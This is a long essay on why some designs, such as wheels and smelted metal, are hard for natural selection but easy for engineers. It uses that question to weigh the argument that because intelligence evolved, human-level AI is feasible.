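# Evolutionary steps that are improbable for natural selection but easy for directed design

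## The argument from evolution to AI, and where it can fail

Engineers make some useful things that living organisms do not grow. A wheel on an axle is easy to make, yet no animal rolls on one. A hobbyist can build a radio, but biologists know of no animal that signals by radio, though many signal by sound, scent or light. These gaps need explaining, because natural selection has had billions of years and has produced eyes, immune systems and brains of great complexity. The gaps also matter for artificial intelligence, because a long-standing argument treats the evolution of human intelligence as evidence about how hard AI is to build. If human intelligence depended on a step that is improbable for selection but easy for designers, its rarity among animals would be only weak evidence about the difficulty of building AI.

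### Natural selection as a search

Natural selection works on heritable differences. A mutation alters a gene in one organism. If carriers of the altered gene leave more offspring on average than other members of the population, the gene tends to become more common, and after many generations every member may carry it. Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a genotype (an organism's genetic make-up) in its environment. The process is in effect a search through possible genotypes, in which each new candidate differs only slightly from an existing organism and has to survive and reproduce before later changes can build on it.

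The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, calculates how slowly natural selection assembles interdependent parts. In his example, mutation A raises fitness by 3 percent, which is a large effect. By the standard formulas of population genetics, a mutation with advantage s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, which for A is 6 percent. If A does spread, it needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N, or 768 generations for 100,000 organisms. A second mutation, B, raises fitness by 5 percent, but only in organisms that already carry A. While one organism in a hundred carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05 percent, and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. B therefore mostly has to wait until A is common, so a mechanism with many interdependent parts takes a very long time to evolve.

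Yudkowsky's contrast is with a programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. That is directed design: search by an agent that has a goal, can model results and can change many parts at once. (The comparison flatters the programmer somewhat, since the afternoon draws on years of training and on tools that other people spent decades making.)

A fitness landscape maps each genotype to its fitness, with similar genotypes placed close together and fitness pictured as height. In snowy country, each slightly paler coat may hide a hare better than the last, so the landscape slopes upward all the way to white and the population can climb it. Other landscapes contain a fitness valley, a set of less fit intermediates between the present design and a better one. If each of two mutations cripples an enzyme on its own but the pair improves it, organisms with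 only one of them are worse off, so the pair seldom appears.

A population is at a local optimum when every small change to its design would make it worse, although a larger change could improve it. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gives the human appendix as an example. The appendix has a limited immune function, but it easily becomes infected, often at a young age, and the infection is life-threatening without surgery. Selection may be unable to shrink it away, because people whose genes give them a small appendix reportedly suffer more appendicitis than others. Each step towards a smaller organ would then reduce fitness, and only losing the whole organ at once would bring the benefit. Surgeons routinely remove the whole organ. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) repeats the example with the caveat "If this story is correct".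 The caveat is fair, because the lower fitness of people with small appendices is presumed rather than measured, and the example fails if the organ's immune function increased fitness more than the infections reduced it.

Evolution also shows path dependence, meaning that earlier changes limit or open up the changes that can follow. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which creates a blind spot. The octopus eye evolved separately. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Moravec (1976) notes that its optic nerve joins the retina from behind, so the octopus has no blind spot. Vertebrates started from the other layout and have kept it, presumably because no series of small improvements leads from one to the other.

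Most current AI systems are produced by a different search method, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all of a model's parameters in the direction that most reduces its measured error. If an image classifier labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, the training program uses calculus to find which way to nudge each of perhaps millions of parameters to reduce the error, then nudges them all together. No change has to spread through a population before another can be made. But the steps are still small and local. The essay *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* raises the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be the best solution in some training environment but that training would miss it, because no path towards it reduces error faster than the paths towards something narrower.

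### The evolutionary argument

Moravec observed in the same essay that intelligence had evolved independently in vertebrates and molluscs, and he took this as a sign that it is easier to construct than people assume. He drew an analogy with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible for heavier-than-air bodies, and in which engineers far surpassed them within a few decades of the first aeroplanes. He argued that, in general, if something evolved, designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task".

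The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that evolution produced human-level intelligence; that if evolution could do it, humans can produce AI before long (by which he meant within centuries); and that there will therefore be AI unless something like a catastrophe or a decision to stop intervenes. The second premise is appealing because evolution works without forethought, whereas people can use their intelligence to get there faster. Chalmers listed ways to resist the argument, including the claim that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. He suggested reading "produced" as "produced mechanically and nonmiraculously", so that anyone who believes in extraordinary luck has to reject the first premise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls the argument a common one.

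Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, took it apart into steps, which run roughly as follows:

- 1′. Evolution produced human intelligence.
- 2′. If so, human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce.
- 3′. If it was not hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- 4′. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before too long.
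- 5′. Engineers will therefore build human-level machine intelligence before long.

(They also examine a version in which engineers rerun natural selection on computers, which replaces 3′ with a premise about computing cost.) Shulman and Bostrom accept 1′ and are willing to grant 4′, so the argument depends on 2′ and 3′. Premise 2′ is only about biology, specifically how much luck it took for intelligence to evolve. Premise 3′ compares two kinds of search, so facts about fossils or brains alone could not establish it.

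Shulman and Bostrom point out that 3′ depends on optimism about engineers, and evidence for that optimism has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Too much optimism also makes the argument pointless, because someone who trusts programmers to find clever enough tricks should expect them to solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution. It then hardly matters how difficult intelligence was to evolve. 3′ is also not obviously safe as a general rule. Yudkowsky, no admirer of natural selection as a designer, conceded in 2007 that nobody could build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. A defender of 3′ can answer that engineers will build one eventually, or that the origin of life was itself a stroke of luck and so falls outside the rule. Either answer may be right, but both show how loosely "hard" and "extremely difficult" are defined.

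### Why human existence is poor evidence

Premise 2′ looks like common sense because evolution produced human intelligence on the one planet it had, which suggests that the task wasn't all that hard. Shulman and Bostrom object by comparing two scenarios. In the first, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the second, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life does. In either scenario, anyone who asks how hard the task was lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

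Shulman's talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, illustrate the asymmetry by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, human observers would most likely find themselves on a planet without it, so its presence in bats and dolphins is evidence that it isn't. But observers would find intelligence on their planet however hard it was to evolve.

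How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason from their own existence. Under one rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, they should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Applied to the two scenarios, this rule multiplies the odds in favour of easy intelligence by 10<sup>1000</sup>, which outweighs any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people may object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion on nearly a priori grounds. Under a rival rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers in some chosen class. If the class is evolved intelligent beings, the mere existence of humans is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, and observers have to look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't bias.

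Convergent evolution, the independent origin of similar traits in separate lineages, is evidence of that sort. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved good memories, visual signaling and tool use, and human observers could have existed even if they hadn't. Crows and elephants provide similar evidence, although they share more recent ancestors with humans. This is evidence against a very hard step between the first nervous systems and brains roughly as capable as those of these animals.

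Octopus intelligence does not show that neurons evolve easily, because the wormlike ancestor that octopuses share with vertebrates already had neurons, which may have evolved by luck. It also does not show that human-level thought evolves easily once neurons exist, because octopus brains may run on principles that do not extend that far. Path dependence adds to the problem. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that whichever kind of nervous system appears first fills the available niches and shuts out a kind with more room to grow, so that most planets hit a dead end early. They also consider the timing of evolution on Earth, following the physicist Brandon Carter, and conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument. In his response, *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers still thought the argument worth taking seriously but gave it a "secondary role", behind the argument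 that engineers could copy a brain in software.

### Hard for evolution, hard for engineers?

Suppose that 2′ is false, and that the evolution of human intelligence included a hard step, a necessary step whose expected waiting time is longer than a planet stays habitable. The evolutionary argument then loses a premise. Does it follow that AI is hard to build?

Inferring that AI is hard to build because intelligence was hard to evolve requires a further claim, that whatever is hard for evolution is also hard for engineers. This is logically equivalent to the converse of 3′, "if something is not extremely difficult for engineers, it was not hard for evolution". Premise 3′ excludes things that evolution reaches easily but engineers find extremely difficult, while its converse excludes things that engineers reach easily but evolution almost never does. Either can be true while the other is false,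 so evidence for 3′ is not in itself evidence for its converse.

The two are easy to confuse. Moravec wrote that if a device is too difficult for human technology, nobody should expect to find it in the biological world. "Conversely", he continued, anything found in nature can't be impossibly difficult to design. Despite that word, the two statements are logically equivalent, and neither gives any reason to think that engineers will be unable to build a design missing from nature.

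The converse, that steps hard for evolution are also hard for engineers, looks false as a universal law. Shulman's slides list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for modern civilisations. The rule can still be a good guide despite these exceptions, none of which is a step towards intelligence. Whether it holds for a given step depends on why that step was hard. If the obstacle was a valley of unfit intermediates, designers can ignore it because they don't have to keep the intermediates alive. But if the product contains a great deal of information that any searcher would have to find, engineers inherit much of the difficulty.

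Language is a candidate for the first kind. A commenter on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* tentatively suggested that evolution faced a chicken-and-egg problem, because putting rich meaning into sounds is useful only if listeners try to recover it, and trying is useless until speakers supply it. An AI system that learns from human text has meaningful language available from the start. The suggestion is plausible, but it explains only how a system might acquire language, not how hard the underlying learning ability was to evolve.

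### Why a useful design may be missing

Bostrom and Sandberg approached the question from medicine and wanted to know when doctors could hope to improve on the human body. For any proposed improvement, they suggested asking why people had not already evolved it. Part of their answer is that evolution has three limits, which can keep a trait from evolving even when it would have raised fitness.

The most basic is fundamental inability. Living cells build with proteins in water, using weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes more than 6.1 electronvolts, about twenty times the energy released when a cell splits one molecule of ATP, the fuel for most enzymes, so evolution was unlikely to produce diamond teeth. Bostrom and Sandberg think it was also unlikely to produce high-performance silicon chips in the brain, however useful they might have been. They add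 that in every such example, evolution must have been unable to achieve the same effect by other means. If it could have made equally hard teeth from another material, its inability to use diamond doesn't explain why teeth aren't that hard.

Natural selection can get trapped in a local optimum, as with the appendix, but not every trap involves a fitness valley between two body plans. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a dangerous anaemia. The best population would consist entirely of people with one copy, but when two such people have a child, the child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting two. Selection therefore cannot hold a population at that optimum, though genetic screening could. Bostrom and colleagues attribute the human advantage to planning, because an engineer can start from the goal, work backwards to the changes it requires and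 make them all at once.

Another limit is lag, because natural selection takes time to spread a beneficial mutation. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years in humans, to spread from one in ten thousand of the population to half of it. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has been under selection for perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 years, and only about 35 percent of adults have it. A lactase pill supplies the missing enzyme at once. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that the three limits overlap, since a trait may lag because evolution is stuck at a local optimum.

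All three cases assume that the finished design would have raised fitness. In a fourth case it would not have, so we can't infer from its absence how hard it was to find. Bostrom and Sandberg treat this case separately, attributing it to changed circumstances or to a mismatch between what people value and what raises fitness. Bostrom and colleagues give contraception as an example. A voluntary way to turn off reproduction may be easy for biology to produce, but selection would have removed it.

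Intelligence may belong partly under this heading. The human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass and uses about 20 percent of its energy. Shulman and Bostrom add that greater intelligence can also mean slower maturation, and that in a deadly environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it learns. If most lineages did not evolve greater intelligence because its disadvantages outweighed its benefits, then human-level intelligence is rare partly for that reason, and not only because of any difficulty in evolving it. Engineers who reward intelligence directly do not face the same tradeoff. A trait's absence alone does not show whether this case or one of the other three applies. For a missing wheel or radio, we would have to work out how much the finished device would have helped the animal and how much a partly evolved one would have hindered it.

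## Why animals have no wheels

The wheel is the best-known case of a useful device that animals lack. Michael LaBarbera, an anatomist at the University of Chicago, opened his 1983 paper *Why the Wheels Won't Go* by remarking that every biologist knows the question and has a favourite set of explanations (passage reprinted in Improbable Research's *Again, Why Don't Animals Have Wheels?*, 2013). The explanations differ on whether evolution failed to produce wheels or wheels would not have helped animals. The wheel is an example of something hard for selection and easy for engineers only if evolution failed to produce it.

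A wheel, in the sense that matters for this question, is a round part that turns freely on an axle, through any number of full turns, while the rest of the body does not turn. It saves energy by replacing sliding with rolling. Talk Science to Me's *Why Don't Animals Have Wheels* (2023) puts rolling friction at up to two orders of magnitude below the friction of dragging. The physiologist Jared Diamond compared the energy that different travellers need to carry one gram of weight one kilometre, in a 1983 article in *Nature*. A Usenet user, alpines (1983), in *Toilets and Wheeled Elephants*, copied out some of the figures: 0.75 calories for a person walking, 0.57 for a person in a wheelchair and 0.15 for a person on a bicycle. (The wheelchair saves only a quarter, so much of the bicycle's advantage must come from something other than having wheels.)

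The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins thinks that a partly evolved wheel would be useless, so selection could not favour the intermediate stages. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that the kind of body animals inherit cannot grow a freely turning part. LaBarbera and Diamond argued that wheels would not help most animals anyway. If that is the only reason animals lack wheels, those living on hard, flat, open ground should have evolved them. If Dawkins or Gould is right, even these animals should lack wheels, however useful wheels would be to them.

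### The half-built wheel

In a 1996 newspaper article quoted in Live Science's *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?*, Dawkins suggested that the wheel may be obvious to engineers but out of evolution's reach, on the other side of "a deep valley". Live Science compares the wheel with the eye, which has far more parts but has evolved repeatedly. A patch of light-sensitive cells tells an animal roughly where the sun is. If the patch sinks into a pit, the animal can judge direction better, and if the mouth of the pit narrows, the pit can form an image. Each stage is useful, and biologists have estimated that the whole sequence could take as little as 400,000 years. A wheel that doesn't turn has no comparable use. On this view, how hard something is to evolve depends on whether the stages on the way are useful, not on how many parts it has.

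Some animals have joints that resemble machine parts. In the weevil *Trigonopterus oblongus*, the upper part of the leg has a screw thread that fits into the hip like a bolt into a nut. Young planthoppers of the genus *Issus* have a row of gear teeth at the top of each hind leg. The teeth mesh when the insect jumps, so that both legs push off within about 30 microseconds of each other. Neither joint can turn all the way round, since muscles, nerves and other soft tissue cross it.

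Such a joint might evolve a wider and wider range, with each increase useful, until the connecting tissue stopped it. Turning further would require cutting the connections, which would not help the animal unless it already had another way to hold the part in place, drive it and maintain it. If there is a fitness valley, it probably lies at this change from a wide turn to an endless one, in which case Dawkins's explanation depends on Gould's.

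Many bacteria swim with a part that rotates endlessly, the flagellum. A motor in the cell's surface, powered by protons flowing into the cell, spins this corkscrew-shaped filament. About half of all known bacteria have at least one flagellum, and some swim 60 cell lengths a second. Neither the motor nor the filament could propel the cell without the other, so the flagellum looks like the sort of device that Dawkins's argument rules out. The usual answer is exaptation, the reuse of an existing structure for a new function. The base of the flagellum resembles a syringe-like structure that some bacteria use to inject toxins into other cells, and a device for pushing proteins out of the cell may have existed before the motor did.

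Biologists dispute whether the syringe or the flagellum came first. *More obsolete Dawkinsian evidence for evolution*, a polemical post on a Springer Nature site, stresses the differences between corresponding parts, such as a ring that has 24-fold symmetry in the syringe and 34 subunits in the motor. It adds that the structural study behind these figures mentions descent only from flagellum to syringe. If descent ran that way, the modern syringe cannot be the flagellum's ancestor, although an older and simpler export system still could be.

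Besides the syringe, two molecular rotors support the case for exaptation. Archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria, swim with a rotating filament called the archaellum. It evolved separately from the bacterial flagellum and appears to descend from pili, the hair-like filaments many microbes use to cling to surfaces. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP, also has a spinning core, and it probably arose when two protein assemblies with separate jobs joined. So evolution has produced continuous rotation more than once, apparently by combining parts that already did something else. The general claim that rotors cannot evolve in stages is therefore wrong, and Dawkins's argument can apply only to large bodies made of tissue.

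### Growing a part that turns freely

In his 1981 essay *Kingdoms Without Wheels*, quoted in *Counterfactual Question of the Day*, Gould asked how blood, nutrients and nerve impulses could cross the gap if our legs ended in axles and our feet were wheels. Dawkins raised the same difficulty, remarking that the blood vessels would tie themselves in knots. Science Musings (1993), a newspaper column, explains why Gould thought only bacteria escape this problem. Molecules can drift across a microscopic gap, but an organ ten times as long has a thousand times the volume to feed through only a hundred times the surface, so diffusion can't supply enough in anything much bigger than a bacterium.

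This is a good argument against a wheel of living flesh, but Diamond objected that a wheel need not be alive, since claws, hair and scales work without a blood supply. The bacterial filament is also lifeless protein, so it isn't really an example of diffusion feeding a wheel. *Scarab beetles at the interface of wheel invention in nature and culture?* (Scholtz 2008) describes how an animal might grow a lifeless wheel. Its body would secrete a ring of horn or similar dead material around an organ, the ring would come loose, and glands would lubricate the gap. Earthworms already do part of this by secreting a ring of mucus around the body that then separates from the skin that produced it.

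A supply line to a living wheel is geometrically possible. *The Straight Dope*, a column in Broward Palm Beach New Times, suggests joining a compact disc to a tabletop with a ribbon and moving the disc in a circle around it. If the disc turns twice for each circuit, the ribbon never winds up. Some merry-go-rounds use this kind of connection. However, nobody has proposed a series of useful stages that would lead an animal to it.

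Driving the wheel looks like a smaller problem. A muscle pulls on the two parts it connects, so it cannot keep turning one of them in the same direction. But it could work a crank, as a cyclist's legs do. Alternatively, the animal could coast on unpowered wheels and push off the ground like a skater or, as Scholtz suggests, with a tail.

Wear seems harder to solve. Claws and hair grow from the base, which replaces what the tip loses, but a detached ring has no base to grow from. The need to replace damaged parts may also explain why the insect *Issus* loses its gears at its last moult. One explanation is that a young insect can replace broken teeth when it next moults, but an adult can't because it no longer moults.

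The crystalline style, found in many clams and snails, avoids all these difficulties and is the only animal part known to rotate freely. It is a transparent rod of protein and sugars that projects into the stomach from a sac lined with cilia (tiny beating hairs). The cilia turn the rod, which winds in strings of mucus and releases digestive enzymes as it dissolves. The rod needs no muscles or blood supply, and the sac keeps adding new material to make up for the wear.

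So Gould's objection fails if he meant that no animal could grow a freely turning part, but it still mostly holds against wheels for travel. The style sits in fluid inside the gut and doesn't support the animal's weight, while a wheel would have to do so on a bearing exposed to sand and grit. Biologists also aren't sure whether the style turns continuously or in bursts.

### Whether a wheel would help

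LaBarbera thought these biological constraints secondary, because wheels perform badly on most natural ground. Obstacles are one reason. Suppose that a wheel of radius r carries a weight W and meets a step of height h. By elementary statics, the horizontal push at the axle that lifts the wheel over the step is

W √(r² − (r − h)²) / (r − h).

The horizontal force needed at the axle to push a wheel over a step is about half the weight on the wheel when the step is one-tenth as high as the wheel's radius. At half the radius it is 1.7 times the weight, and as the step approaches the full radius the force grows without limit. A six-inch kerb can stop a wheelchair, whereas a person on foot steps over it. Small bumps are also far more common than large ones in natural terrain, so small animals on wheels would be obstructed most often. A cart with metre-high wheels rolls over a pebble that would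 stop an ant on wheels.

Soft ground is another reason. A wheel sinks in and has to keep climbing out of its own rut, while a foot compresses the ground only where it lands. Rolling resistance is five to eight times as high on medium to hard soil as on concrete, and ten to fifteen times as high on sand. That could cancel the bicycle's fivefold advantage over walking. Wheels also need room to turn, as LaBarbera illustrated by comparing people on foot with people in wheelchairs. Diamond imagined a rat with retractable roller skates and concluded that it would keep them retracted in most places with vegetation. A rat with wheels instead of feet would also lose other uses of its legs, such as digging and climbing.

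None of this applies in water, so LaBarbera needed a separate argument for why no fish have propellers. That argument depends on the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity, or stickiness. The number is ρvL/η, where ρ is the fluid's density, v the swimmer's speed, L its length and η the viscosity. It is far below one for a bacterium and about a million for a metre-long fish swimming one metre a second. At the bacterium's scale, viscosity stops a swimmer almost as soon as it stops pushing, and a stroke that simply reverses itself carries the swimmer back to where it began, whereas a turning corkscrew keeps moving it forward. At the scale of a fish, inertia dominates, and a flexible tail swinging from side to side can convert 96 to 98 percent of its power into thrust. Diamond put the figure for ship propellers at only about 60 percent, and said the real puzzle was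 why engineers had not developed the flapping foil.

Propellers can be more efficient than the comparison with ships suggests. The propeller of the *Gossamer Condor*, a pedal-powered aircraft, was 88 percent efficient. Still, the ancestors of fish could already swim by bending their bodies, so an early propeller would have had to compete with something that worked well. Rotation isn't the only way to swim at small scales either, because sperm cells whip their tails instead of spinning them.

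If LaBarbera is right, animals should roll where the ground suits it, and some do. *Nannosquilla decemspinosa*, a small crustacean from the Pacific coast of Panama, has legs too short to walk on land. When a wave strands it on a beach, it curls into a hoop and somersaults backwards to the water, rolling for nearly half of each cycle. A spider in the Namibian desert pulls in its legs and rolls down slopes, and the mother-of-pearl caterpillar rolls backwards when attacked. Scarab beetles shape dung into balls and push them for up to several metres. Scholtz reports that this behaviour evolved independently several times and that several lineages later lost it. Rolling seems to evolve fairly easily when the whole animal can roll, or when the round object is not part of its body.

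The same examples suggest that the limited usefulness of wheels does not fully explain why animals lack them. Scholtz points out that some habitats are smooth and hard enough for low rolling friction to help, as the rolling animals show. Yet even there, no animal has a wheel on an axle. Diamond showed that wheels would be a poor choice in most places, but not whether they could evolve in the rest. His evidence therefore does not fully support his conclusion that animals lack wheels because they are better off without them, and not because they could not evolve them.

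The most likely answer combines these explanations. Low usefulness probably explains why animals have no wheels in forests, in mud and in the sea. On beaches and dry plains, the difficulty of evolving the joint must explain more of the absence, and the hard ground may also be too patchy for a body specialized for wheeled travel to be an advantage. In Bostrom and Sandberg's terms, animals lack wheels mostly because wheels would not have raised fitness, and only partly because evolution was trapped at a local optimum.

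### How people reached the wheel

Wheels are easy to make with a drill, but they were harder for their first inventors. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years but have had wheeled vehicles for less than 6,000. According to Live Science, people were already casting alloys and building canals and sailing boats when wheeled vehicles appeared, and the delay was due to the difficulty of the carpentry. A wheel has to work perfectly to work at all, according to the article, because a wheel and axle that are out of round or badly fitted will not turn.

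Alacoque, Bulliet and James (2024), in *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design*, argue for a more gradual origin, in the copper mines of the Carpathian Mountains from about 3900 BC. They start from loose rollers, such as tree trunks laid under a load. These work well, but each one drops out behind the load and has to be carried round to the front, and a narrow mine passage has no room for that. Miners could instead have cut sockets in the underside of the box carrying the load, so that the rollers travelled with it. The rollers would waste energy by rubbing against the sockets, but miners could smooth and grease these surfaces, which they couldn't do with the mine floor. Grooves in the rollers would hold the grease. Wider and deeper grooves would leave a thin middle section between two thick ends, forming a wheelset, which is two wheels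 and an axle in one rigid piece.

The benefit of thinning the middle follows from leverage. If k is the radius of the axle divided by the radius of the wheel, μ the coefficient of friction in the socket and mg the weight of the loaded box, the force needed to push it is

P = mg μk / √(1 + μ²(1 − k²)).

With a plain roller, k is 1 and the force is μmg, the same as for dragging the box over a surface with the same friction. An axle one-tenth as thick as the wheel cuts the force to roughly a tenth. Every reduction in k helps, so a miner who shaved a little off the middle of a roller would have noticed the cart getting easier to push.

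To test whether small changes could lead to a wheelset, Alacoque and colleagues used topology optimisation, a method in which a program calculates where to put material in a block of space. They divided the block into about 1.1 million small cubes, gave them the properties of spruce and set the program to minimise both the pushing force and the structure's flexing under load. The program began with a solid roller and repeatedly adjusted the amount of wood in each cube and the position of the load. Two grooves appeared and deepened, then the middle narrowed into an axle and the ends spread into discs. The search converged after 776 rounds.

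The result depends partly on how Alacoque and colleagues set up the simulation. They worked backwards, looking for a starting design, a goal and a set of physical conditions that would lead the program to a wheelset. They allowed only shapes that a lathe could turn, so every design was round from the start. They also calculated the pushing force with a formula for a roller turning in a socket. The combined score fluctuated during parts of the run, so not every round improved the design. The simulation shows that a smooth route exists from a roller in sockets to a wheelset, but it cannot show that miners took it.

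Alacoque and colleagues rely on archaeology for this. Excavators in the Carpathian region have found more than 150 clay drinking mugs in the shape of four-wheeled wagons, which the Boleráz culture began making no later than 3600 BC. The mugs show wheels fixed to their axles and no trace of harness, and some have sides that resemble basketwork. These features would suit a basket of ore that people pushed by hand. Wheels fixed to an axle turn corners badly because one of them has to drag, but miners could dig straight passages. Wheels that spin separately on the axle came about 500 years later. They steer better and, according to the team's stress calculations, put less strain on the wood. But the team acknowledges that nobody has found direct evidence of rollers in the region, and other scholars place the invention elsewhere or think it happened several times.

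If the mine story is even roughly right, foresight contributed less to the wheel than the contrast between evolution and engineering suggests. The optimisation program used no foresight and made small local adjustments, much as gradient descent does. The intermediate designs between the roller and the wheelset were rewarded in their own right, and each led towards a further design. People also had easier starting materials than an animal has. A log is round, dead and separate from the person using it, and people can cut another when it wears out.

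### Carts, camels and roads

Even people with wheels did not always find them worth using. Richard Bulliet, the historian on the Carpathian study, had earlier noticed that wheeled transport vanished from the Middle East. According to Columbia News' *Professor's Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels*, he dates the disappearance to between about AD 200 and 500 and says wheels did not return to most areas until after 1800. Camels were cheaper, and Macmillan's *The Arabian Camel*, a textbook account, reports that a new saddle had let each one carry a heavier load by about 100 BC. Camels also ate desert plants, whereas oxen needed fodder from farmland, and carts used up scarce wood. Bulliet discusses the change in an interview, *Camel Caravans as a Mode of Production in Postclassical Afro-Eurasia*, whose summary describes the caravan routes as the most extensive overland transport network before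 the railways.

Craftsmen in ancient Mexico made small animal figures with working wheels, but people there did not use wheels for transport before Europeans arrived. They had no oxen or horses to pull a cart. They understood the wheel, so its absence from their roads, like its absence from animals, is weak evidence that it was hard to make.

Wheeled transport also depends on roads. People flatten and harden the ground so that wheels will work on it, and a wheelset made sense in a mine because miners had also dug the floor. An animal born with wheels would have to use the ground as it found it. Some animals do alter their surroundings, as beavers do with dams, but a wheeled mutant would need a smooth track before its wheels were any use, and an animal without wheels would gain little from building a track. A community can avoid this problem by planning both together and sharing the cost.

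The wheel therefore gives only moderate support to the idea that some designs are hard for evolution but easy for directed design. A load-bearing wheel on a large animal probably is hard to evolve, because the joint has no useful intermediate stage. Carpenters avoid this problem by making the parts separately and then assembling them. But rotors did evolve at the scale where they work best, and at larger scales they offered little advantage. Treating the missing wheel as a plain failure of natural selection would overestimate how much engineers can do that selection cannot.

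## Smelted metal, radio and heat engines: technologies without a living counterpart

Smelted metal, radio and heat engines have no living counterpart, for different reasons. Cells cannot stand the heat of a furnace, a partly evolved radio would have been useless, and a heat engine would usually have been worse than muscle. All three look harder to evolve than a wheel, which could at least consist of horn or shell, because they seem to need temperatures, materials or frequencies that living cells don't produce. People began smelting copper about 7,000 years ago, built useful steam engines in the early 1700s and sent radio signals before 1900.

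### Metal without a furnace

Smelting turns ore, in which metal atoms are bound to oxygen or other elements, into metal. In a copper furnace, gas from burning charcoal removes the oxygen. According to *Pyrotechnological Connections?* by Amicone, Radivojević and colleagues, this reaction starts at about 700 °C, but copper melts only at 1,083 °C, and smelting requires about 1,100 °C or more.

Cells die far below these temperatures. *The Adaptability of Life on Earth and the Diversity of Planetary Habitats* gives 122 °C as the highest temperature at which any known microbe grows, though another microbe survives at 130 °C. Since DNA falls apart in water above about 150 °C, undiscovered species are unlikely to tolerate much more heat. Complex cells, the kind that make up animals and plants, tolerate less. The most heat-tolerant one known is a "fire amoeba" from a Californian hot spring, which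 divides at up to 63 °C, according to NPR's *This 'fire amoeba' pushes the limit of what's possible for complex life* (2026).

Metal can also be made without heat. Electroplaters use about a volt to deposit solid copper from a solution of copper salts at room temperature. Bostrom and Sandberg note that bacteria produce microscopic metal crystals. *On the origin of metal species in the human brain* describes traces of metallic iron and copper in protein deposits from people with Alzheimer's disease. Researchers still debate whether the metal formed there, but in a test tube the same protein has turned some of the body's stored iron into metal.

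Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that organisms have no way to join such crystals into continuous metal, so evolution could not produce a titanium skeleton. They are surely right about titanium, which holds oxygen so tightly that electroplaters cannot deposit it from water. Copper is less clear, because it can be deposited from cool water and some fish generate far more than a volt. But an animal seems to have no reason to start depositing copper, since a speck of it would be useless and dissolved copper is poisonous in quantity.

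The figure for diamond, more than 6.1 electronvolts or about twenty times what one ATP molecule releases, applies to one proposed method, in which a nanoscale tool puts the carbon atoms in place. The ratio is nearer twelve inside a cell, where ATP releases about 0.5 electronvolts. Cells can also use many ATP molecules to make one product. Nitrogen-fixing bacteria, for example, use about 16 to convert a single molecule of nitrogen gas to ammonia.

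The harder problem is delivering the energy all at once. If a single step needs energy E, the chance that random thermal motion supplies it is roughly e<sup>−E/kT</sup>, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature kT is 0.027 electronvolts, so the chance of supplying 6.1 electronvolts is about one in 10<sup>99</sup>. A cell would have to make diamond in small steps with a stable intermediate after each, and nobody knows of such a route. Engineers avoid the problem by using very high pressure or very hot gas.

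### Hard parts that did evolve

Animals can make hard parts without smelting metal. Chitons, molluscs that scrape algae off rocks, cap their teeth with magnetite, an iron oxide that smelters use as ore. *Tooth Diversity Underpins Future Biomimetic Replications* reports a hardness of 9 to 12 gigapascals for these caps, three times that of human enamel. Hardened tool steel reaches about 8, so a chiton would gain no hardness from steel teeth. *Integrated transcriptomic and proteomic analyses of a molecular mechanism of radular teeth* notes that magnetite also occurs in bacteria, honeybees, pigeons and salmon. Some bacteria use chains of magnetite crystals as a compass.

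The scaly-foot snail lives at deep-sea vents and has armour that often contains iron sulfide. *The Scaly-foot Snail genome and implications for the origins of biomineralised armour* describes it as the only known animal with iron as a significant part of its skeleton. According to *Uniaxial orientation of β-chitin nanofibres used as an organic framework*, the snail secretes sulfur waste into channels in its scales, so the mineral may have started as a by-product of waste disposal. The iron doesn't seem to be essential, since *Discovery of New Hydrothermal Activity and Chemosynthetic Fauna* describes an Indian Ocean population whose scales lack iron sulfide but whose anatomy is otherwise very similar.

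Ants, spiders and scorpions add metal atoms to protein instead. In *The homogenous alternative to biomineralization* (2021), Schofield, Bailey and colleagues tested fangs, stings and other parts rich in zinc or manganese and found them about as hard as salmon teeth and crab claws. In ant teeth the zinc was spread evenly through the protein, probably as single atoms, with none of the mineral grains that would make a fine edge difficult to shape. One leafcutter ant's cutting edge had a radius of 50 nanometres. The team estimated that keeping such an edge sharp reduces the force needed to puncture stiff material by about two-thirds.

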